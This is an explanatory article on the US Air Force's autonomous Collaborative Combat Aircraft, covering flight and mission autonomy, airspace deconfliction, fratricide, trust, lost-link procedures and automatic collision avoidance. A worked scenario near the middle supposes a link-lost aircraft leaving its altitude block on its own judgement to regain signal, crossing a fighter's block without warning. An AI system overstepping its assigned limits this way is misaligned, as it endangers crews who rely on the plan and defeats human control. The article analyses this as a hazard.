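# Trust and deconfliction in autonomous military aircraft operating near friendly forces

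## Combat aircraft that fly themselves, and the dangers to their own side

An autonomous combat aircraft is a military aircraft whose software chooses and flies its own manoeuvres within orders that people give. The US Air Force is buying a fleet of them, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). These uncrewed jets will fly missions with crewed fighters and add to their reach, weapons and sensors. None is in operational service yet, but in 2026 test units have been flying them close to crewed fighters. At close range, an autonomous aircraft can collide with a friendly one, and it and friendly forces can shoot at each other by mistake.

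Most people know uncrewed military aircraft as remotely piloted drones. The pilot of an MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven aircraft that the Air Force has used for almost two decades, sits in a ground station and steers over a satellite link. An ordinary autopilot can take over the steering, but it only holds a height and a heading or follows waypoints that the crew has typed in. It will keep following them even when a hostile fighter turns towards the aircraft.

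The operator of a CCA states a goal, and the software works out the turns, speeds and positions, so one person can manage several aircraft. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of the Air Force's Air Combat Command described these "intent-based commands" on a conference panel reported by Aerospace America (2026). Tyler Gavin, an engineer at the manufacturer Anduril, told the same panel that the company had deliberately skipped the usual step of building a ground station with a stick and throttle. The operator may be in the cockpit of another aircraft. An F-22 pilot has already commanded an Anduril jet in simulated combat, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*.

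Official use of the word "autonomous" varies somewhat. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called the aircraft "semi-autonomous" in June 2026 and "autonomous fighters" in September. The choice of term depends largely on which functions one considers. The jets fly without a pilot controlling them, but under current practice they need a person's permission to fire.

### Flying the aircraft and carrying out the mission

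Autonomous combat aircraft use separate software for flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy, which decides how to carry out a combat task. FlightGlobal (2026) reported that in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, the mission software will at first handle air-to-air weapons and communication with crewed aircraft, including taking instructions from their pilots and returning sensor data. Other software moves the control surfaces.

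A test flight in February 2026 shows the division in practice. By Gavin's account, flight autonomy flew Anduril's Fury jet to a reserved block of test airspace. Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, then took control and worked through a series of test cards, the written tasks that make up a test flight. Later in the same flight, Anduril's own mission software took over and repeated the cards.

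Suppose a fighter pilot on a combat mission orders a CCA to guard one side of a formation. Mission autonomy would pick a patrol line, choose which approaching aircraft to investigate and request permission to shoot. It would pass each choice to flight autonomy, which would move the control surfaces and adjust the engine without stalling the jet or overstressing the wings. A failure in either system can harm friendly forces. Even flight software that works correctly will carry out a bad tactical choice, such as a turn across the lead aircraft's nose.

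Flying these aircraft autonomously is not yet a solved problem. A General Atomics YFQ-42 crashed in April 2026, and the company's president traced the loss to a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Fighter-like manoeuvring is harder for an autopilot than a Reaper's long, gentle circuits, and it requires new flight software, which introduces new faults.

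Developers also build mission software in different ways. Maj. Trent McMullen, whose squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida tests autonomy on XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for CCAs, told the panel that his team had flown everything from scripted rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. A learned pilot is flying software of the latter kind, whose behaviour comes from machine learning rather than hand-written rules. When a scripted aircraft turns the wrong way, an engineer can look for the rule responsible, but a learned pilot may have no such rule.

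### Collision and fratricide

Test flights have begun to create the conditions for both hazards. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the General Atomics jet was flying with crewed Air Force fighters by September. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes the first formation of several CCAs, in November, with Hivemind flying tactics for fighting beyond visual range. McMullen's squadron has flown an F-15E and an F-16 with two XQ-58s in a two-against-two exercise, mainly to find out how much a human "quarterback" can manage while also flying a fighter.

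Deconfliction is the general term for keeping friendly aircraft and weapons out of each other's way, by plan, by order or by automatic action. It aims to prevent both collisions and mistaken attacks, which are different kinds of error.

Two jets flying head-on at 250 metres per second each close a five-kilometre gap in ten seconds. In formation, the closing speed is almost nil, but the margin is tiny. If a jet 30 metres from its neighbour breaks into a level turn towards it at 4 g, it accelerates sideways at about 38 metres per second squared. The time to cross a gap *d* at acceleration *a* is √(2*d*/*a*), here roughly 1.3 seconds, not counting the time it takes to roll into the turn. No operator can notice the error, understand it and send a correction in that time, so the last safeguard against collision has to be automatic. It requires accurate, current positions and velocities, but little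 information about whose aircraft the other one is.

Fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, can happen even when everyone is flying perfectly. It results from a mistaken belief about the identity of an aircraft or the location of friendly forces, and the shooter may be tens of kilometres from the victim. Crewed air forces have not solved this problem. On 4 December 2026 the US Air Force lost an F-16, probably to fire from another American fighter, according to the preliminary account in Gordon's *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (2026).

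Safeguards for autonomous combat aircraft have to identify friendly forces and control permission to fire. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio exchange in which an aircraft answers a query to show that it is friendly. A tactical data link is a radio network over which military aircraft share positions, orders and tracks, which are running records of where detected aircraft are and where they are heading. Either system can fail and leave a friendly aircraft unidentified. Its IFF transponder may break, or it may drop off the network, so that everyone else's displays stop updating its position.

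Fratricide and collision differ in whether doing nothing is safe, and this decides much of the engineering. Holding fire is nearly always safe for a friendly aircraft being targeted, although it may let an enemy shoot first. Collision avoidance has no such fallback, because flying straight on may cause the crash. Requiring the aircraft to ask a person therefore helps prevent fratricide but is useless in the last second before a collision. The two protections can also depend on the same equipment. If positions for collision avoidance arrive over the same data link that marks friends on the display, losing that link weakens both. Even when the target is correctly identified as an enemy, the missile can cross a friendly aircraft's path.

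For now, people still decide whether to shoot. Borger told the panel that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions, so operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the weapon's release. The directive's 2023 text is looser. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require approval of every shot. McMullen's team has applied the stricter reading even to simulated weapons, requiring its machine-learned pilots to request permission before each launch.

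Both of the Air Force's new jets have fired a real AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert, Anduril's in July and General Atomics' in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Each fired at a digital target in secluded airspace. This was a sensible way to test the launch, but it offers little evidence about fratricide because there were no real aircraft to tell apart.

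### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

People in these programmes talk about building trust, a phrase that covers three things that can change independently. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the aircraft when it could do harm. Trustworthiness means that the aircraft will in fact behave safely and competently in the conditions it meets. Assurance is the evidence for trustworthiness, which can include test records, simulations and mathematical proofs, together with the argument that links the evidence to that conclusion.

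If the company's diagnosis of the April crash is right, the autopilot was already faulty before takeoff, when the people who approved the flight presumably had confidence in it. The aircraft was therefore less trustworthy than they thought. The crash gave them better evidence and may well have lowered their trust, but the design would stay the same until someone repaired it.

Assurance can also change while the aircraft stays the same. Col. Alec Spencer, who directs the Air Force office that approves which weapons an aircraft may carry, told the panel that he wants engineers to stop seeking a 99.9% solution for every clearance and to accept an 80% one when a combat unit's need is urgent. They are to describe the remaining risk, which he then accepts on the Air Force's behalf. Under this policy, the Air Force knows less about a combination of aircraft and weapon when it flies, though the hardware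 itself is no more dangerous. That can be reasonable in wartime, provided that the people who will fly next to the aircraft are told too.

Officers close to the CCA programme sometimes distinguish trust in the aircraft from its technical performance. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the unit that works out how to use the jets, expects small live exercises to produce "the intangibles like trust in the CCA", as Trevithick and Altman reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (2026). He listed technical lessons separately, such as whether the radio works, and thought them equally valuable.

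McMullen argued that trust will require crews to question a software agent after a mission about why it acted as it did, as they would question a pilot in a debrief. The agent's answer adds to assurance if it accurately records what caused the manoeuvre, but a plausible story that the software composes afterwards may raise the human pilot's trust without adding any evidence. With opaque learned pilots, it is difficult to tell which kind of answer the crew has received.

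The sensible aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its abilities warrant. A pilot who relies on a CCA too much may let it fly closer than its software can safely manage, while one who relies on it too little will keep checking it and have less attention for the enemy and other friendly forces nearby.

### The aircraft and the orders in December 2026

Two CCA types are in production, the FQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44A Fury from Anduril. Test aircraft carry the prefix Y, for prototype. A third type, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, is not part of the current production order but had made its first fully autonomous flight by early October (Stassis, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, 2026). At the start of December, two jets of each production type flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large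 exercise with crewed fighters.

In June, the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts to complete development and begin production of Increment 1, the programme's first batch. It aims to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. It bought the mission software separately. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six companies hold six-year contracts that let them compete for software licences: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won money for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, but it can still license software from any of the six.

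The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a common standard that the government owns, should allow any vendor's mission software to run on any compliant airframe. This helps competition but complicates assurance, because evidence about one pairing of software and aircraft does not automatically apply to another. The payment terms are also unusual, in that the share of the licence fee a vendor receives depends partly on operators' feedback and combat performance. This gives vendors a reason to write software that pilots like, which will often, but not always, be trustworthy.

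The planned fleet has grown quickly. In March 2026 officials were still reconsidering an older notional figure of 100 aircraft by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. The June announcement gave the figure of 150 and an eventual fleet of about 1,000. In September Meink set a target of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026), which also reported a 2027 budget request of $996.5 million to start buying them. The service had earlier estimated a price of about $30 million each, a third of an F-35's, and officials now say the price is lower.

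In a fleet this large, even rare faults are a safety risk. If 500 jets each flew an assumed 200 hours a year, a fault that appears once in 100,000 flying hours would occur about once a year. Pilots' workload is another open problem. In December, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that data from CCAs could overwhelm the people who have to make lethal decisions. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, counted this among the challenges the Air Force must address before it fields the aircraft.

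Boeing initially developed the comparable MQ-28 Ghost Bat for the Royal Australian Air Force, and it flew with an American F-15EX during the exercise Valiant Shield 2026, as D'Urso reported in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together* (2026). The Netherlands formalised a partnership with the US Air Force in April 2026 to acquire prototype CCAs, according to Air Combat Command's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

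## Keeping aircraft apart by plans, orders and rules

### The daily airspace plan

Air forces prevent most collisions before takeoff by planning for aircraft to be in different places. In a US-led campaign, the overall commander appoints an airspace control authority, usually the officer who also commands the air operation. This officer publishes an airspace control plan, which sets standing procedures for the campaign, and an airspace control order, which sets particular routes, heights and times. The order usually lasts 24 hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* (2023), and often covers the same day as the air tasking order, which lists the missions.

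Planners divide the air using a small set of measures. An altitude block is a band of heights, say 18,000 to 20,000 feet, in which one aircraft or group may fly. A minimum-risk route is a corridor that exposes aircraft to the fewest known hazards. A restricted operations zone keeps other traffic out of a volume of air during a specific activity, such as a missile launch or a drone's surveillance orbit. The coordinating altitude is a height that divides control between two organisations, so that an army headquarters can manage the helicopters and shells below it while an air force centre manages the jets above. Most of these measures can have start and end times, so two flights can use the same air an hour apart.

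The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014) applies the same established principles to uncrewed aircraft as to crewed ones, but with special care, because other pilots may not see them and they do not always show up clearly on radar. Some also cannot detect other aircraft. Under current doctrine, the larger uncrewed aircraft should appear in the daily order, and planners can give them their own routes and altitudes.

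Tight limits on friendly aircraft and air defences reduce losses to friendly fire, but NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) warns that they can make a force less flexible and let enemy aircraft through unchallenged. US commanders are therefore supposed to state in the plan how much risk they accept. A commander may well accept more risk to a CCA than to an F-22 because the CCA costs far less, but that reasoning fails when the risk is a collision between the two.

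### Control by radar and control by procedure

Under positive control, a controller identifies each aircraft electronically, tracks it and stays in contact with it. Under procedural control, aircraft stay apart because everyone follows orders received beforehand, and nobody has to watch them. Positive control is safer, and the Air Force normally aims for it, but it needs radars, radios and trained people, all of which an enemy can jam or attack. Procedural control is good enough for airspace with little traffic and for places that radar does not reach. NATO doctrine recommends combining the two.

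Procedural control suits software fairly well because blocks, boundaries and time windows can all be expressed as numbers, which a computer can compare with the aircraft's position many times a second. Positive control suits it less well. A controller who sees two tracks converging can tell a pilot directly by voice to turn. With a CCA, the instruction must either go through the person directing the jet, which takes seconds, or reach the jet in a form its software can read.

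Controllers also vary in how much they do for a crew. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), the manual for air combat training, defines five levels of control. At the highest level, close control, the controller gives headings and altitudes and is responsible for vertical separation. At tactical control, the usual level in training, the controller reports targets and the crews decide where to fly. The lowest level, "autonomous operations", means that a crew cannot receive guidance from any controller, not that the aircraft flies itself.

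ALSSA's *Airspace Control* (2023), a handbook for all the US services, contains the most detailed procedures for sharing airspace in war, but its distribution is restricted. Most of the public numbers therefore come from the training manual, which applies in peacetime and is probably more cautious than wartime practice.

### Rules between aircraft in the same fight

Fighters in mock combat deliberately enter the same airspace, so they need rules that still work at close range. They begin in separate altitude blocks. The U.S. Air Force manual requires at least 1,000 feet between neighbouring blocks, or 500 feet if the aircraft are less than 5,000 feet above the ground. When opponents come within 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres), someone calls "10 miles, check blocks", and any aircraft between blocks stops tactical manoeuvring until it is back in its own. Crews can leave out the call if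 every aircraft has accurate positions for all its opponents, for instance over a data link. Two jets flying head-on at 250 metres per second each would cover those 10 nautical miles in 37 seconds.

Once any pilot starts to manoeuvre by eye against another aircraft, crews may no longer rely on the blocks to keep them apart. Instead, jets in mock combat must stay at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart, measured in a straight line. Pilots think of this as a bubble around each aircraft. The minimum rises to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather and around large aircraft such as tankers. The minimum does not apply to formation flying, in which jets routinely fly much closer because they are moving the same way.

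Two aircraft flying head-on at 250 metres per second each cover the last 500 feet between them in three tenths of a second, so pilots have to act long before they are that close. They must break off a gun attack from near the target's nose at 9,000 feet, a distance the aircraft would close in about five and a half seconds at that speed. When two aircraft meet head-on, each passes to the right unless that would make their paths cross, and the one with its nose higher tries to pass above the other.

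All pilots must assume that their opponents have not seen them and may do something unpredictable. An attacker who loses sight of the defender turns away from the defender's last known position. Defenders who have lost both sight and track of the attacker fly predictably, presumably so that an attacker who still sees them can avoid them.

Anyone can end the whole exercise by calling "knock it off". Crews use the call when a danger is developing, a non-participant enters the area, an aircraft has a fault that affects safety or a pilot has lost track of what is going on. Every participant then stops manoeuvring, acknowledges by call sign and goes to a safe altitude or block. "Terminate" stops one engagement within a larger exercise when someone has reached a limit but nobody is in danger. A pilot can give this signal by radio or by rocking the wings.

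The manual sets separate distances for remotely piloted aircraft. These are larger than the distances for two crewed fighters, and they shrink as the crews learn more about each other.

| Aircraft and situation | Minimum separation |
|---|---|
| Two crewed fighters in mock combat, by day in clear weather | 500 feet in any direction |
| Crewed and remotely piloted, before any contact | 1,000 feet vertically or 5 nautical miles sideways |
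| Crewed and remotely piloted, after radio, radar, data link or visual contact | 1,000 feet vertically; the sideways distance may fall to 2 nautical miles |
| Crewed and remotely piloted, with both radio and visual contact | 1,000 feet in any direction |
| Two remotely piloted aircraft in two-way communication | 500 feet vertically |

In training, a remotely piloted aircraft may manoeuvre as hard as its operator likes if it stays within its block. Staying within a block works for a Reaper, but it would severely limit a jet meant to fight beside an F-22. The rules for CCAs are still being written. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) reports that Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for them. Maj. Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA.

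### Which rules software can follow as written

One rule in the U.S. Air Force manual shows the difficulty particularly well. An aircraft may enter another's altitude block only if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- All opponents are more than 10 nautical miles away.
- The pilot can see every aircraft in the group concerned, and no other group within 10 miles is in conflict.
- The pilot cannot see all the opponents within 10 miles but judges that there is no risk of collision.
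- The pilot has confirmed the opponent's exact altitude by voice and keeps the required vertical distance.

Software can check the 10-mile condition as written if it has good positions for everyone. The condition about seeing the other aircraft is worded for a human pilot. A jet with cameras might meet it, but engineers would have to decide whether "seeing" means a single detection or a steady track for several seconds. The third condition calls for judgement, which software can only imitate with a calculation, for instance by predicting every aircraft's path and requiring a certain margin between them. The last condition is worded for people talking to each other, but a data message could do the same job more reliably.

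Most of the other rules can be sorted the same way. Minimum distances, block limits, area boundaries and the 9,000-foot limit on frontal gun attacks are easy to program. So is passing to the right, although the exception for crossing paths requires a good estimate of where the other jet is heading. Rules that depend on sight or hearing need a substitute. An aircraft can see a wing rock only if it has a camera pointing the right way, and a spoken "knock it off" has no effect unless the software understands speech or someone sends the order as data.

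The hardest rules to translate into software concern a pilot's own state of mind. Pilots have to stop the fight when they lose track of the situation, and a good pilot notices this in time. An engineer can approximate this rule by having the software stop the fight when its estimates of other aircraft's positions become too uncertain. Someone then has to choose the threshold, and a poor choice will make the software stop exercises too often or too rarely.

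Stop calls also need protection against misuse. In training, people who practise deceptive radio transmissions are forbidden to use "knock it off" or other safety terms to deceive. An enemy would not follow that rule, so a CCA that obeys stop messages in combat must be able to verify who sent them.

### How a fighter pilot directs an uncrewed wingman

A CCA gets its place from the daily plan and its task from the pilot directing it. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commanded the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, described the arrangement on a panel in February (transcript in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026). The pilot enters an order on a tablet, and a data link carries it to the aircraft's mission autonomy. The aircraft then sends back information that lets the pilot check whether it is carrying out the order as intended, which serves much the same purpose as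 a radio operator reading back an instruction.

Orders differ in how much they leave to the aircraft's software. In an exercise in February 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet drone that the Air Force used as a stand-in for a CCA. Alert 5's *GA-ASI’s MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot* lists the orders as tactical manoeuvres, changes of waypoint, combat air patrols and what the company called airborne threat engagement. A pilot who sets a waypoint chooses the path. An order to patrol leaves the path to the software, and an order to engage a threat also leaves it most of the tactics.

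Col. Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge of buying fighters and advanced aircraft, told the same panel that pilots in simulators at first wanted to control every detail of what the autonomous aircraft did. As they became more comfortable, they gave it something more like "plays", the rehearsed moves of a football team. This reduces the pilots' workload, but they know less precisely where the aircraft will be.

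The person giving orders may also be busy. Search gives the example of a pilot flying at full speed to intercept an enemy, who can give only one order every five minutes. At 250 metres per second, a CCA covers 75 kilometres in that time. Each order therefore has to set limits that stay valid until the next one, including a height band, an area and probably a stop time. Jensen expects dozens of people to deal with the same aircraft over a day as one operator hands it to another. The limits could get lost at each handover unless the aircraft stores them and the new operator sees them.

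### The F-22 and YFQ-44A test of October 2026

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one of the Air Force's new Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, in flight for the first time. Crewed fighters had flown alongside both CCA types during the summer but had not controlled them, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026).

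The Air Force described the orders as "high-level tactical directives". Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported that the jet's own software interpreted them and carried them out in real time, with what the service called dynamic flight manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot therefore decided what the YFQ-44A should do, and the software worked out how to fly it. These descriptions are too general to show how much tactical choice the software had. For example, "patrol this area" and "attack that group" are both high-level directives, but the second leaves the software far more to decide.

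Stassis does not name the cockpit equipment used in the October test, but it was probably the same as in earlier demonstrations, or similar. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that in one demonstration with an MQ-20, the pilot used a tablet connected to GRACE, a computing module that makes it easier to add new software to the F-22. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* adds that the aircraft communicated through L3Harris's BANSHEE tactical data links and Pantera software-defined radios. Helfrich said in February that a recent F-22 demonstration with a stand-in aircraft had used "the exact equipment that we will field".

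The test showed that the chain from a fighter's cockpit to a real CCA works in the air. This step was necessary because the F-22 is the first fighter the Air Force intends to pair with these jets. But the pilot commanded only one uncrewed aircraft, so the test offers little evidence about keeping several apart. A pilot commanding four has to keep four sets of limits from overlapping while fighting.

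### Shared software standards and shared safety limits

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) defines the standard interface between mission autonomy software and the rest of the aircraft, so that a vendor can write tactics without touching the flight software. By February 2026, mission software from Collins was flying on the General Atomics jet, and Shield AI's was flying on Anduril's. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents these flights as proof that mission software can be separated from a particular airframe. Air Force Times reported that the Collins software carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours on its first such flight.

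Separation makes it possible to change the tactics quickly. Jensen hopes that a crew who disliked something the jet did one day could send the problem to the vendor and load a correction the next morning, though he admitted that this may be some way off. But a correction can also change how the jet behaves at the edge of its block, so somebody would have to test that again overnight.

This makes it important to know which software enforces the limits. Helfrich assigned the safety-critical functions to flight autonomy, but Jensen compared mission autonomy to a student pilot who must first learn to stay in the assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft. By Jensen's description, mission autonomy, the software the Air Force intends to swap most often, is at least partly responsible for keeping clear of friendly forces.

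Suppose two vendors both program their software to stay inside a boundary, and a jet is flying straight at that boundary at 250 metres per second. A level turn at 4 g has a radius of about 1.6 kilometres, so the jet must start such a turn at least that far from the boundary. At 2 g the radius is about 3.7 kilometres. If the software starts its turn at 2 kilometres because it expects a 4 g turn, but the flight software on a heavily loaded jet allows only 2 g, the aircraft will cross the boundary, even though each program may have worked perfectly in its own tests.

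A common standard can give every program the same definition of a boundary, including its units and time window. It can also require the airframe to report how hard it can turn. Compliance shows only that the programs can exchange this information, not that they use it well. It is probably safest to enforce the hard limits on the airframe's side of the connection, where they stay in place when the mission software changes, and to give the mission software those limits so that it does not plan manoeuvres the airframe will cut short.

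On the first live flight of the autonomy software in one of these aircraft, the software had to hold an altitude and a speed inside an area on the map, working out for itself which way to turn to stay inside. When the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, Search overrode it and commanded a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision. An ordinary autopilot would have managed this task easily, because it follows fixed rules.

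Search nevertheless argues that operators should expect surprises from autonomous aircraft and judge each on its merits, because a jet that never surprises anyone offers little more than a remote-controlled drone. This argument is persuasive for tactics, but much less so for airspace boundaries. An unexpected attack from the left may be brilliant, and nobody outside the jet's own airspace needs to have predicted it. But if the jet cuts across a closed corner of a patrol area, which Search gives as an example of what such software might do, it can end up in the path of an aircraft whose crew had good reason to think the airspace was empty. Jensen similarly argued that in a strike package of 150 aircraft, everyone has to trust the autonomous ones to stay in their block of airspace, including the many crews who will never give them an order.

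### When the link fails

A remotely piloted aircraft that loses its control link follows a fixed set of actions that people approved in advance. It typically flies to a set point and circles at a set height until the link returns or it has to go home. In training, its crew gives the controlling agency this location and altitude at check-in. Crewed aircraft that lose contact with it must assume the link has failed and increase their separation from the block or orbit where they expect it to be. The drone's crew reports "lost link", and the controller passes the warning to everyone concerned.

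All of these steps depend on predicting where the aircraft will go. Nobody can tell it to move, and if its position reports used the same link as its commands, nobody may know where it is. At 250 metres per second, it can travel 5 nautical miles in 37 seconds, so staying that far from its last reported position is a useful precaution for about half a minute. An agreed height and holding point remain useful for much longer, provided the aircraft goes there.

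A CCA can continue its mission without the link because its mission autonomy is on board and already has its task. In war there is a good argument for letting it continue, since an enemy who could send a whole fleet home by jamming its radios would certainly do so. But the tactical situation keeps changing while the jet is cut off, and friendly fighters may have moved into airspace that was empty when it received its last order.

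A reasonable compromise is to let an aircraft that loses its link continue for a fixed time inside its own block and area, then follow the agreed lost-link route. It would hold its fire throughout, since nobody could give it permission to shoot. It should discard any order that arrives late, because an instruction to climb that was safe when the pilot sent it may be dangerous a minute later. The Air Force has not said publicly how its CCAs will handle these choices.

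### Four uncrewed aircraft, two fighters and one lost link

Consider six aircraft over the same area. The planner gives each a block 2,000 feet deep and leaves the required 1,000 feet between neighbours.

| Aircraft | Altitude block |
|---|---|
| CCA 4 | 30,000 to 32,000 feet |
| CCA 3 | 27,000 to 29,000 feet |
| Fighter 2 | 24,000 to 26,000 feet |
| Fighter 1 | 21,000 to 23,000 feet |
| CCA 2 | 18,000 to 20,000 feet |
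| CCA 1 | 15,000 to 17,000 feet |

The crews also agree what a CCA will do if its link fails. It will stay in its block for one minute while it tries to reconnect. Then it will fly level to its own holding point 30 nautical miles to the west, outside the area, and descend only once it is there. Everyone must use the same altimeter setting, because altimeters work out height from air pressure. An error of half an inch of mercury in the setting shifts an aircraft by roughly 500 feet, which is half the gap between blocks.

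The link to CCA 3 fails while it is flying at 28,000 feet, and its position reports stop. Fighter 2 is directly below, but its pilot does not have to move because the top of the fighter's block is 1,000 feet below the bottom of CCA 3's. The pilot can no longer rely on CCA 3's displayed position to climb through 27,000 feet. CCA 4 stays above 30,000 feet. A minute later CCA 3 turns west, and it reaches its holding point in a little under four minutes. It stays in its own block throughout, so it does not cross anyone else's.

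Now suppose that the software in CCA 3 is allowed to choose how to restore contact. It calculates that a mountain is blocking the signal from its controller and that reception would be better lower down on the far side. The aircraft descends at 6,000 feet per minute. It enters Fighter 2's block ten seconds after leaving its own and comes out at the bottom 20 seconds later. This may be a sensible way to find a signal, but the fighter pilot has had no warning and is relying on a plan that the CCA is no longer following.

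The spacing between blocks also matters. The planner could have saved altitude by putting CCA 3 and CCA 4 only 500 feet apart, which the training rules allow for two remotely piloted aircraft in two-way communication. But when the link failed, the rules would no longer have allowed that spacing, and CCA 4 would have had to climb at once.

If this is an exercise, somebody may call "knock it off", but CCA 3 will not receive the call because it has lost its link. It therefore has to do by default what the call would have required, which is to stop manoeuvring against other aircraft, stay in the block and leave by the agreed route.

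Plans can also fail when every link works. If an enemy fires at Fighter 1, its pilot may dive to escape, straight through the block assigned to CCA 2. In training, someone would stop the fight. In combat, the pilot has no time to consult the plan, and CCA 2 has at best a few seconds to detect the fighter and get out of its way, which is a task for automatic collision avoidance.

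## Automatic collision avoidance between friendly fighters

The US Air Force first used automatic collision avoidance to stop its fighters from hitting the ground. Avoiding the ground is easier than avoiding another jet, because hills do not move and an aircraft can carry a map of them. The ground system has been saving pilots since 2014. The air-to-air system uses the same idea and first worked between two real aircraft in 2003, but the Air Force is not known to have put it into regular service.

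### Avoiding the ground

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious after a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. Engineers first tried to prevent them with warnings, but Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that six different warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate. Pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early, and an unconscious pilot cannot react to any warning.

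The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) automatically flies a recovery when a jet is about to hit the ground. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, the software locates the jet on the map, works out the highest ground ahead and keeps predicting the path the jet would follow if it began recovering now. When that path touches the ground ahead, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. The pilot then gets control back. A conscious pilot can cancel the recovery at any time, or pull harder to speed it up.

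Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how software saved an F-16 student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor, in another jet, called repeatedly for a recovery. Less than four seconds from the ground, the student's F-16 rolled upright and climbed. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the software had flown the recovery until they watched the cockpit recording.

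Three ranked rules governed the design:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the jet lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not impede. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Avoid collision.

Auto GCAS ranks avoiding collisions last among its priorities because pilots can switch the system off, and then it protects nobody. In *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012) apply the same ranking to the air-to-air system because they would rather give pilots partial protection they will use than complete protection they will reject.

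### The nuisance budget

A nuisance activation is an automatic intervention that the pilot judges unnecessary or too early. To find out what pilots would accept, the developers had them fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up manually when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated how anxious they had felt when they pulled up, which helped show whether they had done so sooner or later than they meant to.

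*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) defines the nuisance budget as the time between the moment a takeover would no longer be a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still just clear the ground. Burns put the pilots' own limit at about 1.5 seconds, and her team designed the software to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left, when a pilot who is still diving almost certainly does not intend to be. At 250 metres per second, a jet covers 375 metres in 1.5 seconds and 200 metres in 0.8 seconds.

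The 1.5 seconds makes more sense as time to the last possible recovery than as time to impact, which is how the magazine describes it. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses roughly 450 metres of height in a 5-g pull-up, so it has to start pulling up about two and a half seconds before it would hit the ground.

Earlier systems activated based on height above the ground instead of time. A fixed height leaves too little room in a fast, steep dive and causes needless activations in a slow, shallow one. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a simpler version that keeps AFRL's recovery manoeuvre but starts it at a preset altitude. In the F-16, two chevrons on the head-up display warn the pilot by moving towards each other as a takeover approaches. Auto GCAS test pilots discussed these chevrons in interviews that form part of the evidence on trust.

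AFRL's tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and the F-35 in 2019. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so AFRL's probably predates the latest save.

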